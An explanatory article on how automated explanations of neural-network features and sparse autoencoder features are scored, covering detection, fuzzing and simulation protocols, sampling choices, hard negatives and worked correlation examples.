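# Correlation, detection and fuzzing scores for automated feature explanations

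## Features, explanations and what a scorer is asked to do

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of another neural network respond to. One model reads passages of text that activated one part of the network and writes a short description, such as "names of weekdays". A second model receives only that description and uses it to predict where the same part will be active in other text. The description scores higher when the predictions match the real activity more closely. Researchers mostly apply the method to large language models, which contain too many parts for people to examine one by one.

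A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes long lists of numbers for every token. In some of these lists, each number is the activation of one unit, called a neuron, at that token. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages where its activation is highest and look for what they have in common. This works well for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

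One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with a single on/off neuron and four kinds of input, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two unrelated kinds, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

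### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, the thing to explain is the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for such combinations. It takes the list of activations $x$ that the model produces at one token, rewrites it as a much longer list $f(x)$ that is almost entirely zeros, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b$$

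ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction, the particular mixture of neurons it stands for. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the second term and instead get the zeros by keeping only the $k$ largest entries at each token.

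The full set of features that one SAE learns is its dictionary, and dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. More recent releases cover whole families of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with targets of 10 to 150 features active at a time. Google DeepMind (2025) put the whole release at more than a trillion trained parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

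Training an SAE produces directions and numbers but no labels, so somebody has to work out what each feature responds to. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, counted 1.5 million features in a set of SAEs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Labeling them at one minute each would take one person 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work.

### From activations to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pipeline that most later work follows, applying it to neurons before SAEs were in common use. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the pipeline's three roles: a subject model, an explainer that writes the explanation, and a simulator that predicts activations from it. The subject was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 filled the other two roles. OpenAI,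 where the 2023 team worked, released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI named polysemantic neurons as one limitation, since no short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to many distinct things.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the pipeline to SAE features. They first ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. A passage shown to an explainer or scorer is called a context, and it counts as activating if the feature is active anywhere in it.

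For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens each. Marks surrounded the active tokens, and the activation strengths were listed after each example. One feature's contexts included "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's description of that feature began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

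Next, the scorer receives the explanation and a fresh set of contexts, some activating and some not. It has no access to the subject model or the recorded activations, so it makes its predictions from the explanation, the text and its existing knowledge of language. An ordinary program then compares the predictions with the recorded activations and computes the score. A score can be low because the explanation is wrong, because the scorer is too weak to apply a correct one, or because the feature has no short description.

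Some features drop out before they are explained or scored. In an SAE with 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at each token, the average feature fires on roughly one token in 2,600, or close to 4,000 times in 10 million tokens. But firing rates vary widely. For one such dictionary, trained on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features in a typical layer fired no more than 200 times in their sample, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, so most of the silent features were probably specialised in material that the first sample lacked, rather than dead.

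These explanations describe which text makes a feature active, not how the feature then affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences.

### Two views of an explanation

Bills and colleagues treat an explanation as a predictor of graded activations. Given "the word *stop* after a negation", the simulator should produce a number for every token, high on tokens that match the explanation and near zero elsewhere. The more closely these numbers correlate with the real activations, the better the explanation. On this view, predicting 3 where the real activation is 9 is a partial error.

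The other view treats an explanation as a yes/no classifier of whether the feature fires, regardless of how strongly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the strings that the explanation picks out. EleutherAI (in July 2024) and Paulo and colleagues apply much the same idea to SAE features and whole contexts, so the explanation should separate contexts that activate the feature from those that do not.

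Paulo and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the classifier. Because SAE features are so sparse, they argue, a predictor with only two outputs, zero and the feature's average nonzero activation, could capture most of the variance. Whether it does depends on more than sparsity. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and its nonzero activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect on/off predictor then captures this share of the variance:

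$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For a very sparse feature, $p$ is close to zero and the share of variance explained is approximately $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. If the nonzero activations cluster tightly around their mean, this share is close to 1. If their standard deviation equals their mean ($\sigma = \mu$), half the variance remains unexplained, however rare the feature is. The argument therefore depends on how widely the nonzero activations vary, which sparsity does not determine.

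The second reason seems stronger. Activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature, yet simulation scoring concentrates on them. An explanation that fits those contexts perfectly may also fit thousands of others where the feature doesn't activate, and a test built around activating text will hardly detect this.

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 as graded predictors and tested them as yes/no claims. On average, the neuron did not activate on 36% of the strings that the explanation covered, and half of the strings that activated it fell outside the explanation. Part of this mismatch comes from the test text, since they generated strings to fit each explanation, and the original scoring would seldom have included such strings. Even so, a score of 0.8 as a graded predictor clearly did not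 mean that the explanation was roughly true as a yes/no claim.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that graded measures distinguished correct from incorrect explanations somewhat better than yes/no measures did, when tested on units whose function was already known. They attribute the difference to the information lost in rounding to yes/no and to the difficulty of finding one cut-off that suits every neuron. The cut-off is less of a problem for SAE features, which are exactly zero most of the time, so "active" can mean "above zero".

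All three scoring protocols come from these two views. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in May 2023, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the predictions are correlated with the real values. EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing in a July 2024 post, and Paulo and colleagues, some of whom contributed to the post, developed them further. In detection, the scorer identifies which whole contexts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given contexts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens are the active ones. The name comes from a software-testing technique that feeds a program faulty inputs to find its weaknesses.

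### The statistical measures

Scores for yes/no predictions are computed from four counts, which compare the scorer's answer on each item with the feature's real activity. A yes is a true positive (TP) if the feature is active on that item and a false positive (FP) if it is silent. A no is a false negative (FN) if the feature is active and a true negative (TN) if it is silent.

Precision is the share of yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of active items that the scorer found:

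$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "pet" gets 1 on both measures. "Animal" is too broad, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. "Dog" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Recall alone cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision alone cannot tell "pet" from "dog". (Some authors take the concept as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, which swaps the two names.)

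Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on active items and the success rate on silent ones, and guessing gives 0.5:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common active contexts are, while precision depends on it heavily. Consider a scorer that is right on 90% of active contexts and 90% of silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9 on any mixture. Its precision is also 0.9 if half the contexts are active, but falls below 0.001 if only one in 10,000 is, because false alarms then far outnumber correct detections.

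Some scorers return a degree of confidence $s$ instead of a plain yes or no. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is then the probability that a randomly chosen active item gets a higher $s$ than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ active items $i$ and $n_-$ silent items $j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

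Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 here too, and the score needs no cut-off between yes and no.

Graded predictions call for a correlation. With real activations $a_i$, predictions $p_i$ and means $\bar a$ and $\bar p$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

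The Pearson correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Multiplying all predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change $r$, so a simulator can use a scale of 0 to 10 whatever the feature's units. If every prediction is the same, $r$ is undefined because its denominator is zero. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the activations $a_i$ and the predictions $p_i$, with tied values sharing their average rank. It depends only on the order of the values, not on the size of the gaps between them. On a sparse feature, nearly all the real activations tie at zero, so the result depends largely on how the predictions order tokens where the feature is inactive.

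### A feature for "stop"

A reader can calculate all of these measures by hand using a small example. It is based on a neuron that Leo Gao found during the work of Bills and colleagues. Gao and colleagues later wrote that the neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but that an explanation covering every "stop" still earned a high simulation score. EleutherAI adapted the case to show two opposite mistakes, an explanation that is too broad and one that is too narrow.

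Suppose, then, that a feature fires on "stop" after a negated auxiliary, a helping verb with "not" attached. Here are four contexts of five tokens each, with "don't" and "won't" as one token apiece and activations invented for easy arithmetic:

| Context | Real activations |
|---|---|
| please don't stop singing now | 10 on "stop", 0 on the rest |
| they won't stop the work | 8 on "stop", 0 on the rest |
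| the bus stop was empty | 0 on every token |
| rain fell on the hills | 0 on every token |

The candidate explanations are:

- **Exact:** the word "stop" after "don't", "won't" and the like.
- **Broad:** the word "stop".
- **Narrow:** the word "stop" after "don't".

The broad explanation wrongly includes the bus stop, and the narrow one misses "won't stop". Half of these contexts activate the feature, whereas fewer than one in 10,000 would in ordinary text.

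## Choosing the text on which an explanation is tested

The four "stop" contexts expose both faulty explanations, but a different selection would hide one or both faults. Take a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly and answers yes or no for a whole context. Its balanced accuracy depends on which contexts it receives:

| Contexts in the test | Exact | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop", "rain fell" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
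| "don't stop", "won't stop", "rain fell" | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "don't stop", "bus stop" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all four | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The narrow explanation loses points only if the test includes the weaker activation, "won't stop", and the broad one only if the test includes a context that contains the word "stop" but doesn't activate the feature. A real test samples a few dozen or a few hundred contexts from millions of tokens, so the sampling rule determines which mistakes can lower a score.

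### Corpus, window and number of contexts

Researchers can only test a feature on text where it fires. In the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the features in their 131,000-feature dictionary never fired when the windows were 256 tokens long. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used in the SAE's training, that share fell to 5%, presumably because some features depend on text further back than 256 tokens. Switching to the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, helped even more. Even with 256-token windows, nearly every feature fired at least once, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell from about 30% to 15%. In a smaller dictionary for the same model, with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the original web text. Larger dictionaries seem to contain more features specific to particular kinds of text, so they need a larger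 or better-matched corpus.

The explainer and scorer usually read much less than the full window, only 32 tokens in this case. Moderate changes to that length made little difference to the scores, though Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do poorly at describing features that depend on longer passages.

A short context may leave out whatever made the feature fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut each activating passage to the ten tokens on either side of the active one and ran the model again on the excerpt. Many features no longer fired. They kept a feature only if it fired on at least 90% of its own excerpts and if they found at least 15 examples of it in 2 million tokens of text. Together these two conditions excluded 51% of features in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 79% in dictionaries of a million. The remaining features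 are the more common ones that respond to nearby text.

The number of contexts is a compromise between cost and noise. EleutherAI first tested detection with 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts per feature, and Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. If the scorer is right on a fraction $h$ of the $n_+$ activating contexts and a fraction $c$ of the $n_-$ silent ones, and its errors are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

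$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n_+} + \frac{c(1-c)}{n_-}}$$

With $h = c = 0.75$, this is 0.06 for the smaller test and 0.03 for the larger one. A difference of 0.05 between two features therefore means little in either test.

Test contexts should also be ones the explainer has not read. Otherwise, an explanation can score well by describing a few particular passages. The documentation of Delphi, EleutherAI's library for this pipeline, describes a sampler that splits each feature's contexts into one set for writing the explanation and another for testing it.

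### Which activating contexts

The simplest scheme, random-only sampling, draws contexts from the corpus without looking at the activations. The sample represents ordinary text faithfully, but it rarely includes a context where a sparse feature is active. If a feature is active in one context in 10,000, a sample of 100 contexts has about a 1% chance of including at least one. If the sample includes none, the correlation between predicted and real activations is undefined.

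OpenAI's team faced this problem with neurons in 2023 and also reported scores on a mixture of the strongest activating passages and random ones, now known as top-and-random sampling. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for this choice. Neurons fired too rarely for a random sample to be representative. Many were also polysemantic, so a simple explanation of everything they did might not exist, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem. The scheme later became standard for SAE features because it saves compute. Predicting an activation for every token is computationally intensive, and a few strong examples give a steadier correlation than the same number of random ones.

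Testing an explanation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs biases the score towards explanations that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this bias by starting from a correct set of labels for a unit and doubling the number of positive labels, with the extra ones placed on random inputs, which should lower a useful score. With uniform sampling, the correlation fell for 99.92% of units. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60.26%, because the correct labels already covered the top-activating half of the test and the extra labels seldom landed on the random half. Deleting half of the correct labels lowered the top-and-random correlation for 87.83% of units, so this sampling method catches explanations that are too narrow more often than those that are too broad.

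Oversampling strong activations need not cause this bias, provided that the calculation corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, faced the same shortage of positive cases when they paid people to label images for neurons in vision models. Their solution was importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing an input uniformly and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it under a scheme that favours informative inputs, then

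$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

Here $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\tilde c_i$ the label that follows from the explanation, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. The factor $p/q$ gives less weight to inputs that the scheme oversamples. This weighted scheme reached about the same accuracy as uniform sampling with roughly one thirtieth of the labels. The best version needed a model that takes little compute to guess the labels in advance, but choosing inputs by activation alone also clearly beat uniform sampling. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong activations but omits the weights, so the result applies to an artificial text in which half the passages activate the unit strongly.

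Decile sampling sorts a feature's activating contexts by strength, divides them into ten equal groups and draws the same number from each. The sample covers these contexts evenly but does not reflect how common they are. EleutherAI took five from each group, and Paulo and colleagues took ten. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has a fuzzing score called *eleuther_fuzz* that also samples from different parts of the activation range.

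Weak activations deserve this attention because there are so many of them. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied features from a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They reported that more than 98% of all activations fell in the lower part of the range, where they looked much noisier than the clean pattern at the top. EleutherAI likewise found that weak activations were less related to a feature's apparent meaning and harder to predict, especially in smaller dictionaries. A low score under decile sampling may therefore reflect a noisy feature rather than a poor explanation. A test on strong activations is arguably more relevant to someone who will only look at a feature when it fires strongly. But most explanations are worded as if they covered every activation, so their tests should include weak ones.

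### Explaining from the top or from the whole range

The same choice comes up earlier, when the explainer receives its examples. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of selecting them on more than 500 features, and scored every explanation on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 random non-activating ones. The median scores were close:

| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
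|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Differences between features were much larger than these gaps. For explanations written from the strongest activations, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. The medians also combine two opposite effects. These explanations were better than those written from the whole range at rejecting non-activating contexts, but they missed more of the activating ones. Their accuracy fell steeply towards the lowest deciles, while the accuracy of explanations written from the whole range fell less.

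Part of the advantage for whole-range examples comes from the test. EleutherAI had seen a similar result on GPT-2 features and remarked that an explanation should score higher when the explainer's examples resemble the test contexts. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on strong activations would have hidden the weakness of top-only explanations. They also tried a third score, which measures how similar the explanation is to each context using an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Top-only explanations did slightly better on this score, at 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

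Two individual features show how far the choice can matter:

| Feature | Explainer's examples | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the first feature, the explanation based on only the strongest examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, in chemistry, computing or physical barriers. Weaker examples showed that the feature also responds to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The whole-range explanation mentioned these and scored 0.15 higher on fuzzing and 0.19 higher on detection. The top-only explanation was plausible but wrong, since the feature seems to follow spelling at least as much as meaning.

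The result reverses for the second feature. The explainer wrote about food, leftovers, and eating, serving and storing food when it was given the strongest examples. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity, which scored barely above chance. The food explanation scored 0.89 on a test that covered all ten deciles, so most of the weaker contexts must have fitted it too. The explainer probably missed the pattern because the clearest examples were diluted by weaker ones.

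Since neither selection is better for every feature, it is reasonable to mix them. EleutherAI tried 20 examples from the top 200 plus 20 from anywhere. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 40 examples raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 brought no further gain. Writing one explanation from each selection and keeping the better one would also have worked for both features in the table, but it requires generating twice as many explanations. The contexts used to choose between the two need to be separate from those used for the final score, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

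### Why random negatives rarely catch a broad explanation

Testing an explanation on weakly activating text shows whether it is too narrow. Whether a test also catches explanations that are too broad depends on its non-activating text, which most tests draw at random. For a feature involving the word "stop", random passages hardly ever contain the word, so a scorer can reject nearly all of them without knowing whether the feature also requires a negation.

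Suppose that a feature is active in a fraction $p$ of all contexts, and that its explanation covers all of these but also a fraction $q$ of the silent ones. For a scorer that applies the explanation perfectly,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{precision in ordinary text} = \frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

Suppose a feature is active in a fraction $p$ of contexts, and its explanation picks out all of these plus a fraction $q$ of the rest. If $p$ is one in 10,000 and $q$ is one in 1,000, about ten of every eleven contexts the explanation picks out are wrong. Its precision is 0.09, but its expected balanced accuracy on random negatives is 0.9995. A sample of 100 random negatives has less than a 10% chance of including any context that the explanation wrongly picks out. A larger sample reduces the variance of the estimate, but the expected penalty stays at $q/2$.

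Real explanations can be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for training explainers, reports an example from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature was about web development instructions, but text written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature at all. Text written to fit a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart and some of its objects, activated the feature strongly.

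Writing new text from the explanation, as in this example, is one way to look for false alarms. EleutherAI tried it on 300 explanations for GPT-2 features, and a significant fraction failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. The method can still miss false alarms, because it tests only the cases that the generator happens to write. Given "the word *stop*", the generator might write only sentences with "don't stop", and the overly broad explanation would pass. An explanation that is too narrow also passes easily, because every sentence that fits it activates the feature.

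### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a context that doesn't activate the feature but closely resembles contexts that do. For example, if a feature activates on "please don't stop singing now", then "the bus stop was empty" could be a hard negative. Such contexts are difficult to find automatically for thousands of features.

EleutherAI's proposal relies on feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to divide one concept among several related features. Features with similar decoder directions often have related meanings, so the method finds a feature's nearest neighbours by the cosine similarity of these directions and uses contexts that activate the neighbours as counterexamples. For example, if one feature fires on "stop" after a negation and its neighbour fires on "stop" as a noun, the neighbour's contexts can test whether the explanation distinguishes the two uses.

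Related features often fire together. A negative example taken from a neighbouring feature may therefore activate the target feature too, and a scorer that correctly answers yes would be marked wrong. EleutherAI's first version did not fully account for this, so its results went into an appendix. The fix is to check the recorded activations and keep only contexts in which the target does not fire. If two features nearly always fire together, though, few such contexts will remain, and they may be unusual.

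Delisle and Tan (2026) applied this check in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of eight language models, they took 100 random features from an SAE trained on that model. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B wrote explanations and tested each other's. Each test used up to 50 contexts that activated the feature, spread over four levels of strength, and a second set of contexts that did not activate it. The second set was either 50 random contexts or up to 50 in which a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. Delisle and Tan computed an AUROC from the scorer's confidence in each answer.

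For the standard SAEs, hard negatives lowered the average score on every model by 0.04 to 0.16, whether Qwen or Mistral wrote the explanations. With Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, the average fell from 0.833 to 0.675 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.753 to 0.677 for GPT-2. The Gemma features therefore scored well above the GPT-2 features with random negatives, but about the same with hard negatives. This suggests that much of Gemma's lead came from distinguishing activating text from unrelated text, which matters less to someone who wants to know exactly what a feature responds to.

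Delphi can also find lookalikes without decoder directions, by using an embedding model to search for contexts that don't activate the feature but are close in meaning to those that do. It can show some of these to the explainer, which may then avoid an overly broad description. This search doesn't require the dictionary to contain a suitable neighbouring feature, but because it compares overall meaning, it may favour passages on the same topic over passages that use the same word in another sense. For "don't stop singing", it could return a text about choirs before one about bus stops.

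Parkhamchuk and Payne instead had a language-model agent write its own counterexamples and run them through the subject model. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not activate on them, so the agent changed its explanation to recorded evidence. The agent also wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the supposed trigger, which isolate a single condition more cleanly than text found in a corpus. However, the investigation cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which is too expensive for dictionaries with millions of features.

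### When the feature is at fault

A false alarm on a hard negative may reflect arbitrary gaps in the feature rather than an explanation that is too broad. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not fire on passages about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires there instead. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called incoherent splitting, in which two features divide a concept without any recognisable boundary, for instance by each firing on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each feature looks clean on its own, but contexts from one would be hard negatives for the other, and no short explanation could tell the two apart.

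Tian and colleagues measured such gaps without using an explanation. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating excerpts for a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features that passed their filters had explanations scoring at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

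Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so people rated a sample of the failed texts alongside real activating excerpts, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real excerpts indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, so the gaps seem to be real. In a separate trial, adding an automatically written description to the generator's instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect the descriptions were sometimes too general.

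About 6% of these well-explained features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. This figure may understate how much arbitrary gaps contribute to the drop on hard negatives, because the filters had already removed rare features and those that depend on longer passages, and because gaps are most likely to appear in contexts borrowed from a neighbouring feature. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so a failed hard negative is weaker evidence against the explanation in the largest dictionaries.

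## Predicting the activation of every token and correlating

Simulation is the oldest of the three protocols and the most detailed, because the scorer predicts an activation for every token of every test context. William Saunders devised it for Bills and colleagues' 2023 work on GPT-2 XL.

### From an explanation to a number

Raw activations have different scales for different neurons. One may peak at 3 and another at 40, and a language model cannot infer the peak from a short explanation. The prompts therefore use whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum activation. For a neuron that peaks at 3, an activation of 1.5 becomes 5.

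The simulator's prompt starts with instructions, including a reminder that most activations are 0. A few worked examples follow, each with an explanation of some other neuron and a passage with one token per line, each followed by its scaled activation. The prompt ends with the explanation under test and a new passage in the same layout, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

At each of these places, the simulator has a probability for every token that could come next. Only the eleven numbers from 0 to 10 matter here. If $P_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ at token $t$, the predicted activation is

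$$\hat a_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,P_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} P_t(k)}$$

The denominator rescales the eleven probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the rescaled probabilities are 0.6 for 0, 0.3 for 8 and 0.1 for 10. The most likely number is 0, but the prediction is the expected value, 3.4. The expected value takes the simulator's uncertainty into account, which the most likely number would not.

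A program then puts the predictions from all the contexts into one list, lines them up with the real activations and computes a single Pearson correlation. The real activations are not rescaled, since only the prompts need the 0–10 scale. Averaging a separate correlation for each context would give a different result. It also often fails for sparse features, because the correlation is undefined in any context where the feature never activates, as in two of the four "stop" contexts.

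### Reading probabilities or writing numbers

The all-at-once method leaves every "unknown" in place and reads the probabilities that the simulator assigned to the numbers at those positions. A language model computes these probabilities at every position of its input, so one pass over the prompt yields predictions for the whole passage without generating any text. The worked examples start with a few unknowns before their numbers begin, which makes a number a plausible continuation after a run of unknowns. Each prediction depends only on the text up to that token, as do GPT-2's activations.

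The method needs log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which many commercial services do not return. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that this requirement rules out most proprietary models as simulators. The method can also fail with open models if the software returns only the most likely tokens. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran the all-at-once method on Llama 3.1 8B and lost 21 of 100 trial passages because at some position none of the 20 most likely tokens was a number. With the 100 most likely tokens, 88 of 11,590 passages still failed.

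Token-by-token generation avoids this requirement. In its first form, the simulator gets a separate prompt for each token, containing the text up to that point, and generates one number. The prediction is again an expectation, but over the probabilities of a generated token, which more services provide. A 64-token passage takes 64 prompts. In another form, the simulator writes out the whole passage with a number beside each token, which requires no probabilities. Its predictions are whole numbers, and each can depend on the numbers already written. If the list has the wrong length, the original implementation sets every prediction to zero, so a formatting error looks like a prediction that the feature is inactive. EleutherAI constrained the simulator's output to a valid format, which slowed simulation considerably. In August 2025, EleutherAI made all-at-once simulation the default in its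 Delphi library.

The two approaches can give different scores. Chen also asked Llama 3.1 8B about each token separately, with ten described levels as possible answers. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the all-at-once method averaged only 0.125, and the separate questions averaged 0.057 lower. The wording of the task also changed, so the method alone may not explain the gap, but a gap this large makes it unsafe to compare simulation scores from different set-ups.

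### Scoring the "stop" feature

The four "stop" contexts contain 20 tokens. The real activation is 10 on one of them, 8 on another and 0 on the remaining 18. Suppose a simulator predicts 10 wherever the explanation applies and 0 everywhere else. For the exact explanation, the real activations average 0.9 and the predictions average 1, so

$$r = \frac{(10\cdot 10 + 8\cdot 10) - 20\cdot 0.9\cdot 1}{\sqrt{(164 - 20\cdot 0.9^2)\,(200 - 20\cdot 1^2)}} = \frac{162}{\sqrt{147.8\cdot 180}} \approx 0.993$$

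The same calculation for the other explanations, with and without the bus-stop context, gives:

| Explanation | Tokens predicted at 10 | All four contexts | Without "bus stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "stop" after "don't" and "won't" | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Broad | "stop" in all three contexts | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Narrow | "stop" after "don't" | 0.768 | 0.763 |

Predicting 10 where the real activation is 8 lowers the exact explanation's correlation by only 0.007, while one wrong or missing "stop" lowers the correlation by more than 0.2. Paulo and colleagues likewise say that, for sparse features in general, simulation mostly tests which tokens have nonzero activations.

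How closely this holds depends on how much the nonzero activations vary. The squared correlation for a perfect on/off predictor equals the share of variance derived earlier. If a rare feature's nonzero activations have a standard deviation equal to their mean, this predictor scores about 0.71. Scoring higher requires predicting how strongly the feature activates on each token.

### Scale, outliers and window length

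Because the Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions, a simulator that predicted 1 instead of 10 on each "stop" would get the same results as in the table. OpenAI's code can also calibrate the predictions by fitting a straight line that converts them into the neuron's units, but Chen points out that this cannot change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards. Stretching the predictions unevenly does change the correlation, even if their order stays right. For example, if the real activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4, the correlation is 0.961.

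Strong activations affect the correlation far more than weak ones. If the feature's activation on "don't stop" were 40 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the narrow explanation would score 0.980 and the exact one 0.818, because a simulator that predicts the same value for both active tokens does worse than one that ignores the weaker token. The exact explanation is still the true one, but it scores lower because it includes nothing about activation strength and the correlation mostly reflects one token.

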